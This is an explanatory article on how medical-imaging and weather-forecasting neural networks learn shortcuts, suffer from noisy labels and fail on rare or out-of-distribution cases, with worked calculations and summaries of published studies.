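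Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left or right, which varies from site to site. But the network could identify the source without the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

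Even training and using a network at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 X-rays into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

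### Why naming the hospital lowers the training error

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 X-rays each, and 30% of the patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B have pneumonia. The network outputs a probability of pneumonia. Its loss on an image is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Before it has learned anything about the images, the network can do no better than give everyone the overall rate of 15.5%. Its average loss is then

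−(0.155 · ln 0.155 + 0.845 · ln 0.845) ≈ 0.431

Now suppose the network learns to detect the token that only hospital A uses. It can then predict a 30% chance of pneumonia for images with the token and 1% for the rest. The average loss is 0.611 at hospital A and 0.056 at hospital B, or 0.333 overall. The loss has fallen by 23%, although the network has learned nothing about lungs. A bright token that always looks the same is also probably easier to learn to detect than the faint and variable signs of pneumonia.

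This network looks skilled on the pooled images. There are 310 patients with pneumonia, 300 of them at hospital A, and 1,690 without, 990 of them at hospital B. That makes 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. The network ranks 297,000 pairs correctly (sick at A, healthy at B) and 7,000 wrongly, and it gives the other 219,900 a tie, which counts as half. Its AUC is therefore

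(297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

If a doctor treats everyone with a score of 30% as a suspected case, the network catches 97% of all the pneumonia. But it does this by flagging every patient at hospital A and nobody at hospital B, where it misses all ten cases. Its AUC within each hospital is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Learning to read lungs does not make the network drop the token. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the best prediction combines the two clues:

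odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

Suppose a shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. At hospital A, the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 30:70 to 300:70, a probability of 81%. At hospital B, it raises them from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9%. Each probability is correct for its own hospital. But if a third hospital uses the same token as hospital A and has the pneumonia rate of hospital B, the network will give patients with the shadow an 81% probability of pneumonia when their real risk is 9%.

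To test this account, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but each hospital's share of the cases varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
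| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on the pooled test and worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence that a pneumonia detector uses the hospital than the 99.95% figure, which shows only that a network can recognise the hospital.

### COVID-19 detectors

In early 2020 researchers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so many combined a new collection of infected patients with an old collection of uninfected ones. Any feature that distinguished the two collections therefore also distinguished infected patients from uninfected ones.

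DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind to see what they had learned. For infected patients they used 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and for uninfected patients they used the same NIH collection as Zech and colleagues. The detectors did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Valencia images and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish images of infected and uninfected patients came from one region. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting as infected only the Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist.

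To find the shortcuts, the team made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The team then swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell nearly 300-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

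These detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one such model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies from the first nine months of 2020 that used machine learning on chest images to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Of the 2,212 studies found, 415 passed a first screening, and 62 of those passed a quality check. None of the 62 had produced a model fit for clinical use.

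The 2020 preprint of that review covered 61 studies instead of 62 and rated 54 of them at high risk of bias. Some had used children as the uninfected patients, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. Only 13 studies reported external validation, and in one of these the supposedly external dataset contained the images used to train the model.

### When the test ends in a tie

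Developers normally choose between models by their scores on held-out test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a common situation in which this cannot work. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data.

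Suppose every infected patient in a collection has a round marker on the X-ray, every uninfected patient has a square one, and the lungs also show the disease clearly. A network that relies on the lungs and a network that relies on the markers will both get every test image right. Their answers would differ only on an infected patient with a square marker or an uninfected patient with a round one. The collection has neither, and a larger test set from the same sources would not help.

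In the pooled data, the hospital where an X-ray was taken helped predict the patient's risk of pneumonia, so a network had to use that information to get the best possible test score. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the model that scores best is the wrong one. It differs from underspecification, in which the right and wrong models score equally well and chance details of training determine which one the developers get.

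One such accident is the random seed, which fixes the random numbers that training starts from. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the seed. The test scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. Across the versions, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The test score was only weakly related to this correlation, so it was little help in finding a version that relied less on gender.

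The evidence from medical images is more limited. Skin-condition classifiers with similar overall accuracy varied somewhat more in their results for one of the darker skin types than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. They advise testing a model for the particular clinic and patients it will serve.

### Remedies and their limits

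The obvious remedy is to break the link between source and disease in the training data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply images of both infected and uninfected patients. Janizek adds that better data made a large difference to their results, while the network's design made little. The experiment with equal pneumonia rates supports them, since that network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

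But balancing a dataset across hospitals still leaves it unbalanced across departments and any other features nobody thought of. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) mentions hospital markers, differences in image resolution and patients' demographic traits as possible shortcuts. Ten such features with two values each have 1,024 combinations. A fully balanced dataset would need sick and healthy patients in every combination, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients in the world to provide them.

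External validation works without anyone guessing the shortcut beforehand, and it exposed both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks, but it misses shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that relies on drains will pass a test at any hospital where many of the X-rays show treated patients. In an emergency department, it may miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so some of the performance that survived their external test may also have come from shortcuts.

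DeGrave and colleagues want explanation tools, such as saliency maps, to be compulsory before clinical use. These tools work best on shortcuts a person can recognise, like an arrow or a marker. They help less when most of the image reveals the hospital, because a map that highlights the lungs may be showing the texture left by a particular machine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that researchers need methods for shortcuts that people cannot see. Janizek also warned in the Allen School article that a network can look sound on a few X-rays, with problems that appear only over many.

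Causal methods try to keep only the features whose relation to the disease stays the same across settings. Some compare data from several hospitals and discard features that predict the disease in one hospital but not in another. These methods need the shortcut's relation to the disease to differ between hospitals, so they fail for drains, which accompany treated pneumothorax everywhere. They also fail for the early COVID-19 collections, where source and diagnosis matched perfectly, because discarding every difference between the sources would also discard the signs of disease.

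An intervention, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, would settle the matter. A hospital could X-ray the same patients on two machines, which would expose them to extra radiation, but researchers cannot give patients pneumonia to see how the images change. They have to edit the images instead, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

### Do current models still use shortcuts?

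*RoentMod* (2025) extends this editing from markers to diseases. Its software adds signs of a disease to an X-ray that shows none, and the researchers then check whether a network's predictions for other diseases change. They tested specialised networks and two foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks, and concluded that all of them probably use shortcuts. For instance, adding fluid to the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. The foundation model Ark+ relied on shortcuts least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding. Some of these effects may come from unintended changes that the editing software made. Some diseases also occur together, but that hardly explains the change in hernia predictions.

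*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), which studies a medical model related to CLIP, still treats the chest drain as the typical shortcut for pneumothorax. The paper also cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design consistently maintained its performance when the data changed. The comparison attributed this more to the datasets than to the designs.

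Models that read microscope slides of tissue have the same weakness. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on images from 34 medical centres. Like CLIP, these models turn images into lists of numbers, and for several models the lists grouped the images more by centre than by type of tissue. According to the review, a model can contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. But when the researchers deliberately tied centres to labels in the same test, models with more access to technical cues made more errors.

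The review also reports an attempt to remove information about the hospital from the numbers produced by UNI, one of these tissue models. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. That loss is worth accepting if the model will move between hospitals. The loss may not always be so small, because the scanner or the hospital can also be related to how severe a patient's disease is, and removing information about one may remove some information about the other.

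## Diabetic eye screening: expert labels and the move from laboratory to clinic

Zech and colleagues got their Mount Sinai pneumonia labels from a program that processed the radiologists' reports, which costs far less than paying specialists to read the images again. Google paid specialists to label images for its system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. The system has since moved from laboratory testing into routine use in India, and researchers have measured its accuracy at several stages.

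### Half a million gradings

To screen for the disease, a nurse or technician photographs the back of the eye. A grader then looks for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the smallest vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits, and assigns one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels have begun to grow. Patients with mild disease or none come back a year later. Moderate or worse disease counts as referable, as do signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

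In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 128,175 of these photographs from the United States and India. A panel of 54 eye doctors, some in their last year of training, graded each photograph three to seven times between May and December 2015. The doctors averaged 9,774 gradings each, or about 528,000 in all.

Gulshan and colleagues do not report how long each grading took. At one minute each, the work would have taken about 8,800 hours, or nearly five years for one full-time specialist. At 30 seconds each, it would have taken 4,400 hours. One minute may be too high an estimate, because the busiest doctor graded 62,508 photographs and at that pace would have worked about 30 hours a week for eight months. The two test sets needed another 92,000 gradings, or about 1,500 hours at one minute each. If a specialist's time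 costs $150 an hour, all the labels for this one disease would have cost about $1.5 million at one minute per grading.

On the larger test set, where the majority vote of eight doctors counted as the right answer, the network detected 97.5% of the referable cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity). On photographs from three French hospitals, the figures were 96.1% and 93.9%. Performance levelled off at about 60,000 training photographs, though the team thought photographs from new clinics might still help.

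### Why the experts disagreed

All eight doctors agreed on 85.6% of the photographs that needed no referral, but on only 19.6% of those that needed one. When doctors graded the same photograph twice for the training set, their two answers on whether the patient needed a referral matched 94% of the time.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) investigated why graders disagree. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs separately, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and a specialist reviewed each of these. The ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm in 36% of the 193. In another 20%, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was a sign of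 disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. In 16%, they disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. That distinction can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate, and so whether the patient is photographed again next year or referred.

Some of the disagreement was about the grading criteria rather than what the specialists saw in the photographs. The written definitions do not make clear whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages is moderate or severe. For macular oedema, some specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, although the protocol specified one. Training labels take the place of a written specification, so the specialists were in effect still deciding the specification during their discussions.

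A majority vote removes some of these errors. If each of three doctors independently catches a case with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.75, the formula gives 84%. The three ophthalmologists each caught about 75% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority caught 83.8%, so their misses were much like random oversights. For seven doctors, the equivalent formula gives 93%.

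But if p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When the signs are so faint that each doctor has only a 40% chance of noticing them, a majority of three catches the case 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. A network trained on these votes learns to classify such photographs as healthy, and a test whose labels come from another vote will usually count that answer as correct. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their network may do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss.

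### Labels settled by discussion

Working alone, the retina specialists caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that they later agreed were moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and they found the other 11.9% only through discussion. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

Google labeled 3,737 development photographs by the same procedure and used them to choose between designs and settings, not to train the network. The network learned from nearly 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades. The AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against the specialists' consensus, rose from 0.942 for the 2016 design to 0.986. Krause and colleagues give much of the credit to the set of better labels, which was only 0.22% of the size of the training set. However, they had also enlarged the training set about thirteenfold,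 raised the image resolution and adopted a newer network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

Another of their results makes a better case for it. When they raised the resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 when scored against the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A microaneurysm that had filled one pixel or less now filled about seven, and graders often miss microaneurysms, so scoring against the vote probably counted some of the network's new detections as mistakes. A team with only the vote might have decided that resolution hardly mattered. For moderate or worse disease, though, the benefit of higher resolution was at least as clear with the vote as with the consensus.

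The better labels took a lot of specialists' time. If three specialists each spend a minute on every photograph, grading 3,737 photographs takes about 190 hours in total, before any discussion. Grading the whole training set would take 83,000 hours, or 46 working years. Krause and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" even to have American ophthalmologists regrade the added photographs without discussion, so they used the screening service's existing grades.

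### What wrong labels do to learning and to testing

Wrong labels harm training less when they are random. If each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability q, whatever the photograph shows, the difference between the average labels of sick and healthy eyes is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The network then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many photographs to learn equally well, which is 15% more for q = 3.3% and four times as many for q = 25%. This fits a 2016 finding by Gulshan and colleagues that adding gradings to each training photograph did not improve the network.

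Extra data cannot correct mistakes that graders make consistently, so these mistakes are part of the floor c in the learning curve. In the test by Krause and colleagues, a network that perfectly reproduced the ophthalmologists' majority vote would have missed 34 (16%) of the 210 moderate or worse cases. Their finished system missed six. Many of the mistakes in its training labels were therefore probably random, but the system also missed fewer cases because the team had set its threshold low. It raised 123 false alarms on about 1,600 photographs that showed mild disease or none, compared with 31 for the ophthalmologists' vote.

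Testing suffers more. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten test sets that researchers commonly use to compare models. A program picked out suspicious labels, people checked them, and the resulting estimate was that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. If a system's true error rate is e and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, a yes-or-no test will report an error rate of

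e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

With q = 3.3%, a perfect system and one that errs once in a billion cases both appear to err about 3.3% of the time, while one that errs once in 10,000 appears to err 3.31% of the time. Telling the last two apart would take about 14 million test photographs and exact knowledge of q. Labels with this error rate may still be good enough for ranking ordinary models. In the ten test sets, the ranking did not change when the researchers removed or corrected the wrong labels.

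The distortion is larger in eye screening. If the ophthalmologists' vote were used as the answer key, a reader who matched the specialists' consensus on every photograph would appear to miss 31 of 207 cases, or 15%. Gulshan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested the same trained network and varied only the number of gradings behind each test label. With one grading per photograph instead of an average of 4.5, the network's specificity at 97% sensitivity appeared to be 36% lower.

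Even a unanimous label can be wrong. The graders inferred macular oedema from fatty deposits in a flat photograph, but a proper diagnosis generally needs a stereoscopic image or a scan that shows the retina's depth. Graders cannot recover the missing depth information by discussing the photograph.

### Refused photographs in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for grading, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could return a result in ten minutes. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the system detected 97% of referable retinopathy in a test on 25,326 stored photographs from the country's screening programme, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against the graders'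 98%.

Graders could read all 25,326 photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics to study what happened with unreadable photographs. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

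The system also had to upload each photograph, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses lost time retaking and editing photographs, and they were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. The system did help some nurses, including one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

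The system rejected these photographs by design. Its network estimates both the chance of disease and whether a photograph is good enough to grade, and the system gives no diagnosis if the second estimate falls below a set threshold. Ungradable photographs had seemed a minor problem in the 2016 test because its main results excluded every photograph that most doctors called ungradable. These made up 1,158 of the 9,946 photographs in the larger test set and only three of the 1,748 in the French one.

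The filter changed how the mismatch showed up. Imagine that the system errs on 3% of good photographs and would err on 20% of poor ones. In a clinic where a fifth of the photographs are poor, answering every time gives an error rate of

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.4%

If the system refuses to grade the poor photographs, its error rate on the rest stays at 3%, but a fifth of all photographs get no diagnosis. Developers who looked only at its accuracy on the photographs it graded would see no difference between the laboratory and the clinic.

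Rejecting a photograph is safer than grading it wrongly only if the patient then sees someone. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede describes how the team stopped referring these patients automatically and instead had eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside the medical records, which saved some patients a needless journey. Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in research at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

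A filter can also let bad photographs through. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed another system on hospital photographs of eyes with dilated pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a test of it in India, where field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and did not dilate pupils. The system accepted about 35% of the photographs that were too poor to grade. Much of the mismatch between the hospital and field photographs led to wrong answers. The system detected only 72% of referable disease, and about 70% of its positive results were wrong.

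*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained from the start on the kind of photograph it was meant to grade. The developers used handheld pictures of 16,247 undilated eyes, taken by field workers at 20 Indian sites, and the system reached 93.9% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity. Comparing these figures with Google's somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the developers tested it by cross-validation, in which the training and test photographs come from the same collection. Still, it needed far fewer images than Google had used, and training on photographs that matched the conditions of use probably explains much of its advantage.

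### Accuracy in daily use

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested Google's system live at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They analysed 7,651 patients, none of whom had already been diagnosed with severe disease. The system gave its result immediately, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists determined the correct diagnoses.

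The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, missing about one in twelve, and the specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Their specificity was almost identical. If the system's misses were independent of the specialists', together they would miss only 1.3% of these cases. The true figure is probably higher, since faint signs are hard for both to detect. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some because of ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

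The largest check of the system in routine use comes from southern India, where the Aravind eye hospitals had used it to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew random samples about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, totalling 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each patient. The study kept only photographs on which they could reach a consensus, so it left out some of the most ambiguous ones.

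| Setting | What counted as a case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored US photographs, 2016 (Gulshan and colleagues) | Moderate or worse, or macular oedema | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Live use at nine Thai sites (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues) | Vision-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in India (Brant and colleagues) | Severe or proliferative | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Routine use in India (Brant and colleagues) | Severe, proliferative or macular oedema | 95.9% | 94.9% |

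The definition of a case differs between rows, so they show only that accuracy stayed roughly similar after the system left the laboratory. The system still classed many photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, including 20.9% of the Indian photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Among Indian photographs from patients over 60, it classed nearly a third as ungradable.

The Indian sample contained 146 severe or proliferative cases. The system graded four of them as moderate, but it still referred all 146 patients to a specialist because moderate disease also leads to a referral. Brant and colleagues describe this as a clinically important miss rate of 0%. By the rule of three, 146 cases without a miss show only that the rate is probably below about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this advanced, so a 2%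 miss rate would mean that it failed to refer roughly 450 others. The sample contained 398 sight-threatening cases when macular oedema was also counted, and the system failed to refer 3.7% of them, or about 15.

The programme has continued to grow. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, but they give no accuracy figures with that count.

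### Why 97 percent was enough

A system that misses 3% of severe cases is about as accurate as the image classifiers that safety engineers consider unfit for critical work. It can be useful here partly because its task is so narrow. It looks for one disease and its complications in one kind of photograph, always of the same part of the body. The alternative for many patients was a grader who missed more cases, or a wait of weeks. The disease also usually progresses slowly enough for yearly screening, so a patient whom the system misses may get another chance. That chance is smaller for those with the most advanced disease. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years.

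In Thailand a specialist also checked every image. At Aravind's small vision centres an ophthalmologist reviewed each case by video link, and at its hospitals ophthalmologists examined every patient. Patients at the diabetes clinics had less protection, because they had only the photograph and the system's grade. The system could err towards caution because specialists would examine the people it referred. About half of the patients it graded as severe or proliferative did not have disease that advanced.

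Aravind was one of the three Indian hospital groups that supplied training photographs in 2016, so the later success in its clinics is weaker evidence of how well the system would work in hospitals that supplied none. Google now advises developers, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, to value the quality of data over its volume and to use training data that reflects real conditions. It also recommends monitoring after launch, because patients and clinics change.

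Monitoring also needs expert labels, and its samples contain few severe cases. The Indian samples contained about eight severe or proliferative cases per quarter. If the system began to miss one in ten such cases, 43% of the quarterly samples would still show no misses.

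## Storm forecasts: events stronger than any in the record

An eye clinic can find more severe cases by photographing more patients, but a weather service has to wait for strong hurricanes, and the atmosphere produces only a few a year. Researchers have trained neural networks that forecast the weather for the whole planet and, on average, beat conventional forecasts. It is less clear how far people can trust the networks' forecasts of a storm stronger than any in the training data.

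### Learning from 37 years of weather

A conventional forecast comes from a physics-based model, a program that solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model learns from past weather instead. FourCastNet, one of the first, describes the atmosphere with 20 quantities, such as wind and temperature, at about a million points around the globe. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, the network M computes

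x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where θ again stands for the adjustable numbers. Training shifts θ until the outputs are close to the weather that actually came six hours later. To look further ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

The training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced it by running a physics-based model over several decades and correcting it with observations. FourCastNet trained on the years 1979 to 2015, which gives about 54,000 examples at four snapshots a day, but a single hurricane can appear in dozens of them. A storm that occurs once in 200 years on average has an 83% chance of not appearing in a 37-year record.

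More funding can provide better instruments and faster computers, but collecting another 37 years of weather data still takes 37 years, and the climate will have changed by then. Even a well-observed city can have too short a record. When the US weather agency added Hurricane Harvey to its Texas data in 2018, its estimate of Houston's once-in-a-century daily rainfall rose by more than three inches, according to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026).

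Storm warnings need high assurance because people who get no warning may not leave in time. *FourCastNet* (2022), which introduced the model of that name, itself called for more rigorous studies before anyone treated such networks as a mature way to forecast hurricanes. The question of whether they are ready has since become more pressing, because the United Nations wants early warnings to cover everyone by the end of 2027 and AI models are cheap enough to run that they could help poorer countries get there. But McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a model comparison organised through the World Meteorological Organization, write that warning services need "robust guarantees of prediction quality".

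Testing can't easily provide such guarantees. ERA5 shows about 20 storms of the strongest category between 2018 and 2023. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, forecasting all 20 correctly would show only that a model's miss rate is probably below 14%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 such storms without a miss, or about 90 years of storms at the same frequency.

### Deleting the strong storms

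An AI model might learn from weak hurricanes how pressure, wind and moisture interact, and then forecast a strong hurricane without having trained on one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by deleting the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Deleting known storms creates artificial gray swans, so researchers can compare the model's forecasts with what really happened.

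Meteorologists sort tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, into five categories by wind speed. Sun and colleagues instead used the air pressure at a storm's centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or stronger, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They deleted from the training data every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data. As a control, they made another training set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping every strong storm.

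They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random numbers, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Networks trained on the full record or on the control set predicted this increase about a day too late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened immediately, then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

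The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, until the real pressure neared 988 hPa. After that, the forecast storm strengthened much more slowly. When a forecast began with the storm already past that point, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards pressures found in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable and was about to break down.

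A service that relied on these networks would have told people to expect a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. The output would have contained no warning of the error, and the usual tests would have missed the problem because the networks scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts failed because they broke the laws of physics. Away from the ground, the winds circling a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy

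g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what the circling air needs to balance it. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both kinds of network broke this balance, and the networks trained on strong storms did no better than the others. Missing examples, rather than missing physics, therefore seem to explain the difference between them. It also means that a network can forecast a storm's strength fairly well while getting its structure wrong.

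The experiment covers one model and one kind of event, partly because each network took a week to train on four large processors. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because most learn the same way, but they call this speculation.

### Storms from another ocean

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from large storms outside the tropics, but these examples didn't help. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so low pressure comes with a different wind pattern in each.

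Training on strong tropical storms from one ocean did help the networks forecast strong storms in another. Sun and colleagues made two more training sets, one without the western Pacific's strong storms and one without the North Atlantic's. They then tested the networks on Category 5 storms from the ocean whose strong storms had been removed. The networks forecast that every storm would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as networks trained on the full record on three of the 13 Pacific storms and worse on the rest, perhaps because they had trained on fewer strong storms. The western Pacific accounts for about half of the storms that the global deletion removed.

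Sun and colleagues had not been sure they would get this result, because the inputs implicitly contain the location and a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places. The result means that an event unprecedented for a city is not necessarily a gap in the training data, which may include similar events from thousands of kilometres away. This may be why GraphCast, another AI model, did well on the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. Dubai had no precedent for it, but *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that similar weather in other regions made the forecast possible.

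A developer who wants to know whether the training data cover a dangerous event must search the global record for events with the same mechanism, but a storm stronger than any in that record has no such precedent.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested AI models on real record-breaking weather, so they didn't need to delete any data. Their study, first released as a preprint in August 2025, compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each of 244,450 squares of land and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value in 2020 that went beyond these counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but the number of separate events is far smaller because a single heatwave can set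 records in many neighbouring squares.

Over all of 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all forecast ranges, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most ranges. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller typical error at almost every range. Its lead was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

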